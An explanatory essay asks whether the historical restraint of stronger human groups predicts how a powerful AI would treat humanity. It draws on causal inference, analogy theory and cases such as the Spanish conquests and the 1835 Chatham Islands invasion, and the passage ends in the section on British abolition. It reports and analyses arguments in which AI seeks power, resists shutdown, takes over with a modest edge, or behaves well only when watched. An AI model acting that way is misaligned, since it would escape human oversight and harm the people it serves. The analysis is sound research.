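# Shared human nature and what human power imbalances can tell us about AI

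## The argument and its background

People debating the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often cite historical cases in which one human group became much stronger than another. Some strong groups conquered, enslaved or exterminated their neighbours. Others traded with weaker peoples, protected them or left them alone, sometimes for centuries. Writers who fear advanced AI and writers who do not can therefore both find precedents, and both assume that how humans have treated one another is a fair guide to how machines might treat humans.

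One objection to that assumption is that when the strong held back, they did so largely because of things they shared with the weak as human beings: empathy, ties of kinship, common norms, and the chance that they would lose their power. An AI system might have none of these, and human restraint would then be a poor guide to its behaviour.

### Two uses of history

Miller (2026), in *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, pairs thirteen ways a superintelligence (a system far more capable than the best humans) could go wrong with cases where something similar has already done serious harm. The first is takeover by a stronger party. British settlers in Australia met small, dispersed Aboriginal communities, seized their land and treated their institutions as negligible, and Miller thinks a superintelligence could come to stand in the same relation to all of humanity. Miller also cites the Spanish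 conquests of Mexico and Peru, which Kokotajlo (2020) had already used in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*. Kokotajlo, who claimed no training as a historian, cautioned that the cases were suggestive and proved nothing about AI.

The economist Garett Jones draws the opposite lesson. According to *AGI & War*, a short essay in reply to him (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI as capable as humans at any task), Jones pointed out that very unequal powers already live side by side, and took this as evidence that superintelligence need not end in disaster. The essay gives the example of the United States, which could perhaps overrun Mexico but trades with it instead. *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, discusses Assadi's case that property rights have been a stable and very useful means of coordination throughout human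 history, and that highly capable AIs would want a similar system. His essay *The case for AI property rights* cites the differing forms of property in the Roman Republic, Song China and eighteenth-century Britain.

In this report, a power asymmetry is a relation in which one party can impose its will on another with little loss to itself. The stronger party shows restraint when it does not kill, dispossess or subjugate the weaker one, even though it could and would gain by it. A group that leaves its neighbours alone because it cannot reach them, or because they have nothing it wants, is not showing restraint. Gain here means whatever the stronger party could take, before subtracting any losses from reprisals or broken trade. If those losses were subtracted, a group deterred by fear of them could not count as restrained.

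Real cases fit these definitions to varying degrees. *AGI & War* itself describes a permanent occupation of Mexico as extremely hard. If that is right, the asymmetry is smaller than a comparison of armies would suggest.

### How developers make a language model

Most of the AI systems now at issue are language models, which produce text one small piece at a time and increasingly operate computers the same way. Developers build them in stages, only some of which involve imitating people.

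Pretraining comes first. The developer gathers an enormous quantity of text, most of it by human authors, and cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A training program compares this forecast with the token that actually came next and computes a penalty, normally

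penalty = −log p(next token | preceding text).

If the model gave the right token a probability of one half, the penalty is about 0.7 (using natural logarithms). If the probability was one in a hundred, the penalty is about 4.6. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the penalty would have been smaller, and repeats this over a vast number of examples. Nobody writes rules of grammar or manners into the model, but people's writing is full of promises, apologies, threats and excuses, and a model cannot predict it well without picking up the patterns in them.

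A pretrained model can plausibly continue almost any text, but it is not yet a useful assistant. Developers usually train it further to predict the text of sample conversations, and then use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure grades them, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more probable. Sometimes the grades are based on people's choices between pairs of answers, often through a second model trained to predict those choices. For programming and mathematics, the grades may come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Training with automatic checks will reinforce a method that passes even if no person would use it.

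Reinforcement learning can also work without human text, as in programs that learn a board game by playing against themselves. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, grants that imitation of humans has substantially shaped today's language models. However, he expects AGI to come from reinforcement learners of a different design rather than from language models. He thinks these systems would lack the human drive to win other people's approval unless programmers deliberately put it in. Because "advanced AI" can refer to either kind of system, a claim about what it will lack may be true of one but not the other.

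### Why AI systems might gain more power than people have

Part of the case is commercial. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, observes that the more tasks people can hand to an AI system, the stronger their incentive to build it. Nobody can spell out every step of a complicated job in advance, so the valuable system is one that can take a goal and work out the steps itself, as a mechanic does when a customer complains of an odd noise. Thompson also cites a 2024 survey in which 2,778 AI researchers estimated a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

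A system that finds its own way to a goal also chooses its own intermediate goals. The usual worry about this is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will seek power and resources because these help with almost any goal. In Thompson's example, a robot that must clean a factory does better if it can amass supplies. Il Foglio's *What if AI didn’t want to destroy us* (2026) summarises the version that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defend. In their version, any level of intelligence can go with any objective, and nearly every objective requires an agent to survive, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, so an agent need not be malicious to seek these things.

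*The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* uses considerations of this kind to argue that humanity will be permanently disempowered by 2100. It is practically possible to build AI that could disempower humanity by then, and if so, incentives and coordination failures mean that somebody will build it. Aligning an AI, or giving it the goals its designers intend, looks like a hard technical problem, and many actors may try, so some powerful systems will be misaligned. Disempowering humanity would be useful for a wide range of misaligned goals.

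Others doubt particular steps in the argument. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* stresses that the classic arguments depend heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over very easily and by many different routes. Without that assumption, an AI's choice about whether to try is much more complicated. *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to describe ways mutually powerful agents settle down together without subjugation or eradication. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, notes that any estimate of how likely takeover is depends on empirical questions about future technology and the setting in which it will operate.

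The objection from shared human nature concerns what would happen if AI systems did come to hold such power, and whether human history can help predict it. It does not require settling these disputes.

### The argument in five premises

Set out in steps, the objection is this:

1. Stronger human groups sometimes held back from killing, dispossessing or subjugating weaker ones.
2. They did so largely because of empathy, kinship, norms and the possibility of reversal, meaning a change of fortune that would put them or their heirs in the weaker position.
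3. These causes depended on features that both sides shared as humans.
4. Advanced AI may lack those features.
5. So human restraint is weak evidence of AI restraint.

The last line is a conclusion, numbered with the rest for convenience. "Shared human nature" refers to the features in (3), namely the evolved psychology, bodily vulnerability and life course that members of all human groups have in common.

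Soares defends something close to (3) and (4) in *Niceness is unnatural*. He argues that humans are kind because kinder ancestors had more children, presumably because they were better at forming alliances. But other traits, such as a reputation for honesty, could also have won allies, and the form kindness took in humans depended heavily on the details of their ancestry and brains. For instance, he finds it plausible that people model other minds with the same machinery they use to model their own, so that imagining another's pain can itself hurt. An AI with a different internal design might never develop anything like this. Soares offers this as an example of how much the details matter, and says he is not claiming to have shown that AIs will lack empathy. The "may" in (4) reflects the same caution.

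"Weak evidence" in (5) has a fairly exact meaning. Let R be the fact that strong human groups sometimes held back, and let A be the hypothesis that a powerful AI would hold back. R supports A to the extent that the ratio

P(R | A) / P(R | not A)

is greater than 1, that is, to the extent that one would expect the human record to look as it does more if A is true than if A is false. Suppose that human restraint came from features which AI systems lack. People would then have left much the same record whichever way AI turns out, the ratio is close to 1, and R should hardly change anyone's mind. But a ratio close to 1 is not a ratio below 1. Someone who accepts all five lines has no reason yet to expect a ruthless AI, only a reason to stop counting human mercy as reassurance. The expectation of ruthlessness needs support from elsewhere, and instrumental convergence is where its defenders usually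 look.

The argument also relies on the unlisted assumption that empathy and norm-following are not merely the human version of something any mind would acquire if it grew up among other agents with desires of their own. If they were, human restraint would be evidence about AI even if no AI ever had a human feeling. Soares wrote his essay against roughly this view, that training among other agents, with rewards for playing nicely, might commonly produce kindness.

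Each numbered line has its critics. Yudkowsky and Soares dispute the claim that the strong sometimes held back. They point out in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that humans failed to respect the property even of humans from other cultures, so there may have been little restraint to explain. Matthew Barnett attributes the restraint to incentives, arguing against Byrnes in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that people mostly avoid antisocial strategies because those strategies don't benefit them. Robin Hanson responds to the claim that the causes depended on shared humanity by arguing, in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), that most of what humans pass on has been cultural for ten thousand years, and that culture can pass to machines. The reply to the suggestion that AI may lack the relevant features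 is that it learns from human writing and could have "learnt from us how to behave", as a headline in Il Foglio puts it. The conclusion can be challenged on the grounds that AI may lack human vices as well. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* argues that a machine that never evolved has no survival instinct to give it an impulse to dominate.

### Psychological and structural restraint

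A raider may spare a village out of pity, or because he plans to come back for next year's harvest. The villagers cannot easily tell which, and for one season the reason makes no difference to them. But it matters a great deal if the raider learns that he will never return, because the next harvest then gives him no reason to spare them.

Pity in this example is a psychological restraint, one that comes from what the stronger party cares about. Pride in following norms is another. The interest in next year's harvest is a structural restraint, one that comes from the stronger party's situation. Fear of retaliation and need for the weaker party's work are also structural. Much of the disagreement between Barnett and Byrnes is about which kind of restraint keeps ordinary human society peaceful.

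Thompson's model contains an unusually pure case of structural restraint, because the AI in it gives human welfare no weight at all. The AI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which humans own. If it trades for the zinc it earns E. If it steals the zinc and the humans do nothing, it earns a larger amount, S. If it steals and the humans punish it, it suffers a loss of P, so that

S > E > −P.

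The humans lose H if they let the theft pass, and C if they take back the zinc and impose the punishment. They will therefore punish only when C is smaller than H. An AI that foresees this trades when C is smaller than H and steals when C is larger, though its attitude to humans is the same in both cases. Thompson then removes the threat of punishment and looks for other incentives that might also lead an AI to trade rather than steal, such as competition between several AI systems for what humans produce.

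A situation can also push the parties towards conflict. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that under present law humans and AIs are likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best move is to disempower or destroy the other, whatever the other does, even though the conflict would badly harm both. They propose changing the situation by giving AIs basic private-law rights, including the rights to make contracts and hold property.

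*AGI & War* replies to Jones that restraint which depends on circumstances lasts only as long as those circumstances do. At present, people are a country's most valuable asset and are hard to control by force, so an invader would destroy much of what it came for. Once AI can do the work, the value of human labour falls to the cost of running an AI, and people must live off what they own. Land and ore are far easier to steal than labour. A country that now gains more from trading with its neighbour than from invading it could then seize the neighbour's resources and use copies of its own AI to work them.

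The difficulty with psychological restraint is knowing what the stronger party cares about. Byrnes imagines someone who secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. He expects the robot to acquire something closer to a desire to be noticed following the rules than to the hoped-for feeling that following them is right, which would leave it no reason to behave when nobody is looking.

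Psychological restraint need not be human, since developers might succeed in training a real concern for people into a system that has no body and no kin. Some structural restraint, however, depends on the human life course and so isn't available to every agent. Barnett observes that people uphold norms against harming the elderly partly because they know that they will be old themselves. Software does not grow old as people do, although he thinks AIs might fear being overtaken by more capable successors. Fear of retaliation requires much less, because the stronger party needs only to have something to lose and to face someone able to take it away.

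## Why the historical record cannot isolate the effect of shared human nature

To measure how much human restraint owed to shared human nature, a researcher would need to compare cases in which a powerful party faces a weaker party of the same nature with cases in which the weaker party has a different nature. The history of human groups supplies only the first kind. Medical statisticians often face similar gaps, and their vocabulary helps explain what researchers can and cannot learn from the existing cases.

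### Three terms from medicine

The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) gives an imaginary example in which heart transplants look harmful only because doctors gave them mostly to patients in critical condition. Of twenty patients, thirteen receive a transplant and seven of them die (54%), while three of the seven who do not receive one die (43%). But the transplant makes no difference to the death rate among critical patients or among the others. Two-thirds of the critical patients die with a transplant (six of nine) and two-thirds die without one (two of three). Among the others, a quarter die either way.

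Severity of illness is a confounder here, meaning that it differs between the cases compared and also affects the outcome, so an observer mistakes its effect for that of something else.

The correction is possible only because three critical patients went without a transplant. If the doctors had operated on all twelve, nobody could tell from these patients how critical cases fare without the operation. Estimating a factor's effect requires overlap, which means the data must contain cases both with and without that factor.

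An effect modifier is a factor that changes the size or direction of another factor's effect. The textbook divides the same twenty patients by sex and supposes we know whether each would die with and without a transplant. Transplants would raise deaths among the ten women from four to six and lower deaths among the ten men from six to four, so the average effect across all twenty patients is zero. A trial that enrolled only men would correctly show that transplants save lives, but a doctor who relied on that result to treat women would cause additional deaths.

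### A factor that never varies

British settlers dispossessed Aboriginal Australians, while the United States trades with Mexico. The two pairs differ in period, population, weapons and law, and any of these might help explain the different outcomes. Shared human nature cannot explain the difference, because both parties were human in each pair. It is present in every historical comparison between human groups, so it cannot confound those comparisons, but they cannot measure its effect either.

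Shared human nature becomes a confounder when someone compares power imbalances between humans with those between humans and AI. If AI systems one day treated people worse than most empires treated their subjects, an observer could not tell whether the cause was a larger gap in power or the lack of a shared nature.

Effect modification is also a problem for forecasts based on history. Suppose historians established that trade makes strong groups more likely to spare weak ones. This might be because merchants learn the other side's language, marry into its families and come to like the people they deal with, in which case trade might do nothing to restrain an AI. Or it might be because war would cost more than it brought in, in which case trade could restrain an AI too. The historians' finding would be sound either way, as the men-only trial's finding was. The difficulty is in extrapolation,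 which Khosrowi's *What's successful extrapolation* describes as carrying a causal effect measured in one population over to a distinct target population.

### Forty unequal pairs

An invented example makes the size of the gap plain. A historian compiles forty pairs of very unequal groups and judges that the stronger group showed restraint in 24 of them, or 60%. All forty pairs are human. Let q be the rate at which the stronger parties would have shown restraint if they had shared no human nature with the weaker ones. The effect of shared nature is then

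0.6 − q.

The forty pairs give no information about q, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If q is 0, all the restraint depended on shared nature. If q is 0.6, shared nature made no difference to the rate. If q is 1, human nature made the other sixteen groups violent. The effect therefore lies somewhere between +60 and −40 percentage points, which is the full range possible when nothing is known about q. Studying 4,000 pairs instead of forty would make the historian's 60% figure more precise but would add no information about q.

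In *When Can History Be Our Guide?*, the political scientists King and Zeng (2007) describe a milder version of the same problem. They imagine knowing how much foreign aid countries receive after one natural disaster in a year and after three, but having no data on countries that suffer two. Without any assumptions, the figure for two disasters could be anything. If we assume that aid changes smoothly with the number of disasters, the known values on both sides narrow the range a great deal. The same assumption narrows the range for four disasters much less.

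King and Zeng, in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, prove a general result about such cases. Take two models, g₁ and g₂, that give about the same answer at a point x* in the middle of the data. Suppose that their slopes never exceed L₁ and L₂. At some other point x, their predictions satisfy approximately

|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × |x − x*|.

The models' predictions can therefore differ more for cases further from the data, and studying the data more closely will not show which model is right about those cases. Even this loose bound applies only to a factor that comes in degrees. If human nature is either shared or not, and it is shared in every case we have, nothing limits how much difference its absence could make.

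King and Zeng also reanalysed an influential study of United Nations peacebuilding and found that its central conclusion about the effect of UN intervention was highly sensitive to the choice of model. *A Comment on Diagnostic Tools for Counterfactual Inference* (2017) reports simulations in which their diagnostic tests often indicate a danger of extrapolation where none exists. This is a reason to be careful about the tests' results for any particular study, but it does not help with the forty pairs, because no test is needed to see that the second set of cases is empty.

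Forecasters still need a first estimate of the risk from superhuman AI. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collects reference classes, sets of past cases that might supply one, while granting that such AI is in a real sense unprecedented. The historian's 60% could also serve as a first estimate, but using it unadjusted assumes that q is also about 0.6, meaning that shared nature made no difference. The forty pairs don't support that assumption, though there may be other good reasons for it.

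### A toy model with three causes

Since there are no data on q, a forecaster needs a theory of why the strong held back. Here is a very simple one, again with invented numbers. In any unequal pair, empathy is enough to produce restraint with probability 0.3, norms with probability 0.3 and the prospect of reversal with probability 0.2. Each works or fails independently of the others, and the stronger party attacks only if all three fail. Then

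P(restraint) = 1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.61,

which is close to the historian's 24 in 40. An AI that had neither empathy nor norms but still faced reversal would show restraint 20% of the time. If training gave it empathy and norms at half strength, the figure would be 1 − (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.8), or about 42%.

Other numbers fit the forty pairs just as well. If empathy and norms are each 0.05 and reversal is 0.56, the total is again about 60%, but an AI restrained only by the prospect of reversal would hold back 56% of the time instead of 20%. This second set of numbers resembles Barnett's view that restraint comes mostly from incentives, while someone who thinks it comes mostly from social feeling would prefer the first. We cannot tell from the overall rate of restraint which set is right.

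The model also assumes that the three causes are independent, and they may not be. The people who pity the weak may be the same people whose norms protect them. If empathy and norms always worked or failed together, the total would be 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44%, even with the three probabilities unchanged. One cause may also work through another. A ruler who fears reversal may hold back partly because he imagines himself in the weaker position and feels pity. If half the effect of reversal depended on empathy, an AI without empathy would keep only 10% from fear of reversal, rather than 20%. The causes may also substitute for each other. If rulers who feel no pity take more care over treaties, removing empathy would lower the total by less than the model implies.

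A more serious fault is that the model includes no causes of aggression. Human nature also includes hatred and the love of glory, which an AI might lack. Every trait in the model restrains the strong, so removing one can only lower the rate of restraint. The forty pairs are compatible with any value of q up to 100%, but the model's assumptions rule out every value above 61%.

### When an argument from analogy holds

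People who cite Cortés in arguments about AI usually have only one or a few cases, and they reason by analogy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), someone arguing this way starts from known similarities between a source and a target, notes that the source has some further feature, and infers that the target has it too. Here the source is a pair of unequal human groups, the target is humanity facing a powerful AI, and the further feature is conquest or restraint, depending on who is arguing.

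Counting similarities is a poor way to judge an analogy, because irrelevant similarities add no support. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein: "has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to infer that congruent line segments do. Counting differences against an analogy has the same problem, since many differences are also irrelevant.

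In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed three conditions for arguments by analogy. The source and target must share observable properties. In the source, those properties must be causally connected to the feature being inferred. And the target must not be known to lack any property essential to the source. The last condition explains why physicists could not go on treating heat as a fluid, since conservation is central to the theory of fluid flow and heat turned out not to be conserved.

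Hesse did not define "essential", and an objection in the encyclopedia is that what counts as essential should depend on what the analogy is for. For example, a square encloses the most area of any rectangle with a given perimeter. This is a good reason to suspect that a cube encloses the most volume of any box with a given surface area, even though the box's third dimension seems like an essential difference.

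Paul Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010) requires the arguer to first say how the known similarities are linked to the further feature in the source case, whether by a cause, a proof or a strong correlation. That link determines which features matter. The analogy then holds only if no known difference between the source and target cases removes something the link depends on.

Bartha's test gives different results for different uses of the same history. Kokotajlo argues in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that a takeover does not require a godlike advantage. The Spaniards fought mostly with swords, their guns took two minutes to reload, and they won in stages, adding allies after each victory. They gained control of an empire by using a modest edge in arms and tactics against divided opponents. This does not obviously depend on the invaders sharing a nature with the invaded,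 so the conquests are some evidence that an AI with a modest edge *could* take power. Whether it *would* is a separate question, because Cortés and Pizarro wanted gold and rank, and an AI that wanted neither would differ from them in a critical respect. The hopeful analogy has the same weakness. If the United States leaves Mexico alone partly because its citizens would be ashamed to do otherwise, then an AI's lack of shame is also a critical difference.

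*Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* argues that Bartha's criteria still rest on ambiguous terms such as "essential", "relevant" and "critical". The objection has force here because someone who explains human restraint by incentives will deny that the lack of a shared nature is critical, while someone who explains it by fellow feeling will insist that it is. Bartha's criteria cannot settle which of them is right, but they do show that the disagreement is about what caused restraint in the human cases, and that listing more resemblances will not resolve it.

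The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general scheme for analogies will work. He thinks each analogy depends on a particular fact that is true of both things being compared. Galileo could infer mountains on the moon from bright points ahead of the advancing sunlight because light casts shadows there as it does on Earth. For powerful agents, the corresponding fact might be that any agent that would lose more than it gains by fighting will keep the peace. If that is true of both humans and AIs, we can argue from one to the other without relying on empathy. But the argument would cover only the restraint that came from the prospect of such losses.

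### Gaps and bias in the record

Even the 60% in the invented example may be inaccurate, because historians do not see a random sample of pairs. Peoples whom their neighbours destroyed leave fewer accounts than peoples who survived. If half the cases without restraint left no trace, the sixteen on record would represent 32, and the true rate of restraint would be 24 in 56, or 43%. The recorded rate could also be too low, since a chronicler has little to write about when a strong kingdom leaves its neighbour alone. If half the cases of restraint went unrecorded, the true rate would be 48 in 64, or 75%.

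Victors also wrote most of the accounts. The story that the Aztecs took the Spaniards for gods may be an example. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk traces it to Francisco López de Gómara, who relied on interviews with conquistadors back in Spain, and adds that no primary source supports it. This bias matters especially when historians try to explain why conquerors showed restraint. A conqueror who spared a city because he was short of men had a strong incentive to say he did it out of mercy, and the people he spared had little means of checking.

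Modern writers then choose among the cases that survive. Miller chose the cases in *Precedents for the Unprecedented* for the harm they did, which is a reasonable way to show that such harm is possible but doesn't show how often it happens. In reply to a comment, Miller agreed that including successful defences would have made it stronger. Kokotajlo started with Cortés and Pizarro because he already knew of them as probably the most extreme examples, then found Afonso after searching for about twenty minutes for another. Asked about failures, he guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died, and noted that Cortés and Pizarro very nearly did the same.

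Better sampling could correct much of this and bring the 60% closer to the truth, but q would remain unknown because the lost peoples and their destroyers were also human.

### Indirect ways to vary the missing factor

King and Zeng warn that a better model cannot help with a question so far from the data. Better data, better theory or a different question might help. *Causal Inference* recommends making a question precise by describing the randomised experiment that would answer it. Here, the experimenter would randomly assign each of many weak societies to a powerful human neighbour or an equally powerful AI, then compare the results.

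Nobody could or should run this experiment, and its result might depend on which AI was used. A language model trained on human writing and a program that learned by playing against itself would lack different parts of human nature. It is more useful to ask about one part at a time, such as empathy or the expectation of growing old. Many of these parts vary among people, unlike shared human nature as a whole.

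Empathy varies among people, so researchers can ask whether those who feel very little at the sight of another's pain treat people in their power worse. But such people still have bodies and relatives, and they grew up among others who punished cruelty. Social distance also varies, from kin through neighbours to foreign enemies. If restraint fell steadily as social distance grew, one might extend the trend to a party with no ties to humanity, though King and Zeng distrust this kind of extrapolation.

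Human treatment of animals involves power between species, but humans are the stronger party. A person can feel for a dog, so these cases show how far human feeling extends but provide little evidence about an agent that has none. In laboratory games, the experimenter can randomly assign who holds power over whom, which removes much of the confounding found in the historical record, but the stakes are small and the players are human.

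Tests of AI systems come closest to supplying the missing cases, in which the stronger party does not share human nature. They put an AI system in a position to help or harm people and record what it does. But a language model is trained on a great deal of human writing, so it is hardly a clear example of an agent without human traits, and a system that its developers can still retrain or switch off is not yet the stronger party.

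The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how archaeologists handle a similar shortage of direct evidence by combining moderately strong analogies with other kinds of evidence. Researchers could study restraint by the powerful in the same way. If people with little empathy, players in laboratory games and AI systems all exploited the weak more when a particular motive was missing, the agreement would be stronger evidence than any one result, because the studies have different flaws. However, most of these sources share the flaw that the party holding power is still human.

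## How stronger human groups treated weaker ones

The argument's first premise is only that strong groups sometimes restrained themselves. A few clear cases are enough to establish that, but not how often it happened. Cases that ended badly are also useful, because some of the things that might have protected the weaker groups were present and failed.

### Cortés and Pizarro

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés captured the city in August 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He approached the emperor Atahualpa with promises of peace, took him hostage at their meeting, collected a roomful of gold as ransom and had him killed anyway. The Spaniards completed their conquest of Peru in 1572.

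At first neither commander could easily impose his will. As Kokotajlo recounts, the Spaniards had to fight their way out of Tenochtitlan in the summer of 1520 and lost many men. For the final assault Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local warriors, many from peoples who resented Aztec rule. The power imbalance came with victory, so the years afterwards are the better test of restraint. The Spaniards could have kept the treaties they had signed with their allies, but they broke them and took control of the whole region.

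Few Spaniards spoke the local languages, so they needed the people they had conquered. They ruled through native nobles and took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour. A commenter on Kokotajlo's later talk adds that the Tlaxcalans, who had fought beside Cortés, were treated better than other peoples. Cortés soon had a son with his interpreter, Malintzin, and many of his men had children with local women. This dependence and these family ties affected how the Spaniards governed, but did not stop them from conquering.

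Kokotajlo uses the conquests to argue against the belief that an AI system starting out in one laboratory would need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined before it could take over. His third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and sometimes against enemies who had more cannons. All three men began with a tiny share of the resources in the regions they attacked and quarrelled with other Europeans during their campaigns. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him.

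Kokotajlo thinks better weapons explain only part of this. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home. He guesses that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more practice. The Portuguese had been taking African ports for a century, and Pizarro could copy Cortés.

The usual objection is that disease explains much of the Europeans' success. Readers of Kokotajlo's essay cited Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* and Charles Mann's *1493*, which stress that Europeans brought infections to which Native Americans had no immunity. The objection is strongest for Peru, where an epidemic, probably of smallpox, had killed the previous emperor and his heir, and two surviving sons had then fought a civil war. Kokotajlo replies that in Mexico, smallpox spread only after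 Cortés had taken the emperor hostage and fled Tenochtitlan. It also struck Cortés's own allies, and he still had to defeat an enormous army to take the city. Disease played no part in Afonso's victories.

If disease mattered more than Kokotajlo allows, the conquests are weaker evidence that a modest advantage is enough for a takeover. They are still just as informative about how much restraint the stronger side showed, because an epidemic cannot explain why the 168 men who came to rule Peru killed a prisoner who had paid his ransom.

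### The Chatham Islands, 1835

The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, about 900 kilometres east of New Zealand's South Island, are much more closely related to the Māori than the Aztecs were to the Spaniards. *Contextualising the Decisions of the Native Land Court* (Boast, 2010) cites archaeological work tracing both peoples to the same eastern Polynesian settlers. The Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates Māori claims against the Crown, even called the two "the same people", according to the NZ Herald. Boast, who gave evidence to the tribunal for one of the Māori tribes involved, thinks this is an overstatement, because the Moriori developed a distinct culture during centuries of isolation. Nunuku's law, which forbade war and killing, was at the centre of that culture.

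In November and December 1835, a European ship made two voyages to the Chatham Islands, carrying about 900 members of two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama. Most of the 470 or so on the first voyage were sick when they landed, according to *Chatham Islands* in Te Ara, New Zealand's official online encyclopedia. Around 2,000 Moriori lived on the islands at the time. They could probably have killed the first arrivals, despite the newcomers' guns, but instead they fed them and nursed them back to health.

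When the newcomers' intentions became clear, about a thousand Moriori men met in council. According to Te Ara's *The British*, the younger men wanted to fight and argued that they outnumbered the invaders two to one. The elders answered that Nunuku's law was a covenant with their gods, and the council kept to it. The invaders then attacked. The historical summary in the New Zealand Parliament's *Moriori Claims Settlement Act 2021* says that by Māori accounts the invaders killed about 300 people, a sixth of the population, and that they enslaved the survivors.

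Far more Moriori died after the invasion than were killed in it. In 1862 Moriori elders listed 1,663 people who had been alive in 1835, leaving out many children whose names nobody could recall. *1862 Moriori Petition* (2018) counts 226 of them as killed directly by the invaders, 1,336 as having died afterwards and only 101 as survivors. Many of the later deaths came from ill-treatment and from what the Moriori called *kongenge*, or despair. Te Ara attributes others to diseases that Europeans had brought.

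The invaders did not have to kill the Moriori to get land, since the Moriori had met to discuss how to share theirs. The invaders had suffered misfortune themselves, leaving their homeland in Taranaki in the 1820s, but this did not make them more merciful. They had little reason to fear the Moriori, and had chosen the islands partly because they expected little resistance. Their customs also permitted the killing. Rakataau, a Ngāti Mutunga claimant, told a land court in 1870 that they had caught everyone, killed those who ran away and acted "in accordance with our custom". The court awarded more than 97% of the land to Māori.

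Two peoples with shared ancestry therefore behaved in opposite ways within a few weeks, each following its own norms. Kinship cannot explain the difference, because it was the same for both.

Norms on the islands could also change. Hirawanu Tapu, the scribe of the 1862 petition, wrote that the killing stopped when the Christian gospel arrived. He was writing to a Christian governor whose help he wanted, so he had a reason to credit the gospel. But even by his account, Māori continued to keep and trade slaves. Britain annexed the islands in 1842 but did nothing to help the slaves until the late 1850s. A magistrate announced the end of slavery in 1863.

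### Spain debates the humanity of the conquered

In Spain's American colonies, people argued openly about whether the conquered were fully human. Some colonists justified war and enslavement by claiming that the Indians were not, and Catholic priests complained to Pope Paul III. Those complaints led Paul to issue the papal decree *Sublimis Deus* in 1537, according to Empire and American Religion (*Sublimis Deus*, 2026). The decree's English text at New Advent calls the Indians "truly men" and forbids anyone to take their liberty or property, even if they are not Christians.

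The bull was poorly enforced. The Spanish government resented the pope's interference and pressed him to revoke the bull, though it is unclear whether he formally did. The National Library of Medicine's *AD 1537* says that Spain's leaders adopted the bull as policy, but that conquistadors and colonists violated it and officials kept using forced labour. Doctrine of Discovery's *On the Papal Bull, Sublimis Deus* argues that Paul never meant to end Spanish rule, so the most the Indians could hope for was freedom under the Spanish crown.

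Charles V, who ruled Spain, went further in 1542. His New Laws banned the enslavement of Indians and restricted the encomienda, a grant that entitled a colonist to tribute or labour from particular Indian communities. No official could make new grants, and existing ones would return to the crown when their holders died. The colonists in Peru rebelled under Gonzalo Pizarro, Francisco's half-brother. In 1545 Charles withdrew the rule that returned grants to the crown, though he kept the ban on slavery. In 1546 the rebels killed the viceroy who had tried to enforce the laws.

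In 1550 Charles V ordered a halt to new conquests while a panel of theologians and lawyers at Valladolid considered whether such wars were just. The scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda argued that they were, drawing on Aristotle's idea that some people are slaves by nature. He also said that war would stop human sacrifice and prepare the Indians for conversion. Bartolomé de las Casas, a friar who had once held an encomienda, spent five days reading out his reply. He defended the Indians as rational people whom missionaries should convert by persuasion. The panel met again in 1551 and left no known collective verdict.

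Las Casas seems to have cared deeply about the Indians, but the crown had its own interests. It lost tribute when Indians died, and colonists who could leave whole communities to their sons might become a nobility too strong for a distant king to control. Sympathy and self-interest both favoured the New Laws, so we cannot tell from them how much sympathy alone would have achieved.

Agreement that the conquered were human protected them less than the priests might have hoped. Sepúlveda could accept that the Indians were human and still think them fit to be ruled by force. Colonists who accepted the pope's teaching could still want the Indians' labour, and for most of them the labour mattered more.

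### Britain abolishes the slave trade and slavery

British ships carried more than three million Africans into slavery before Parliament banned the trade in 1807. In 1833 it voted to abolish slavery in most of the empire from August 1834. The act covered about 800,000 people, most of whom had to go on working for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices" until 1838. Parliament paid the owners £20 million in compensation and the former slaves nothing.

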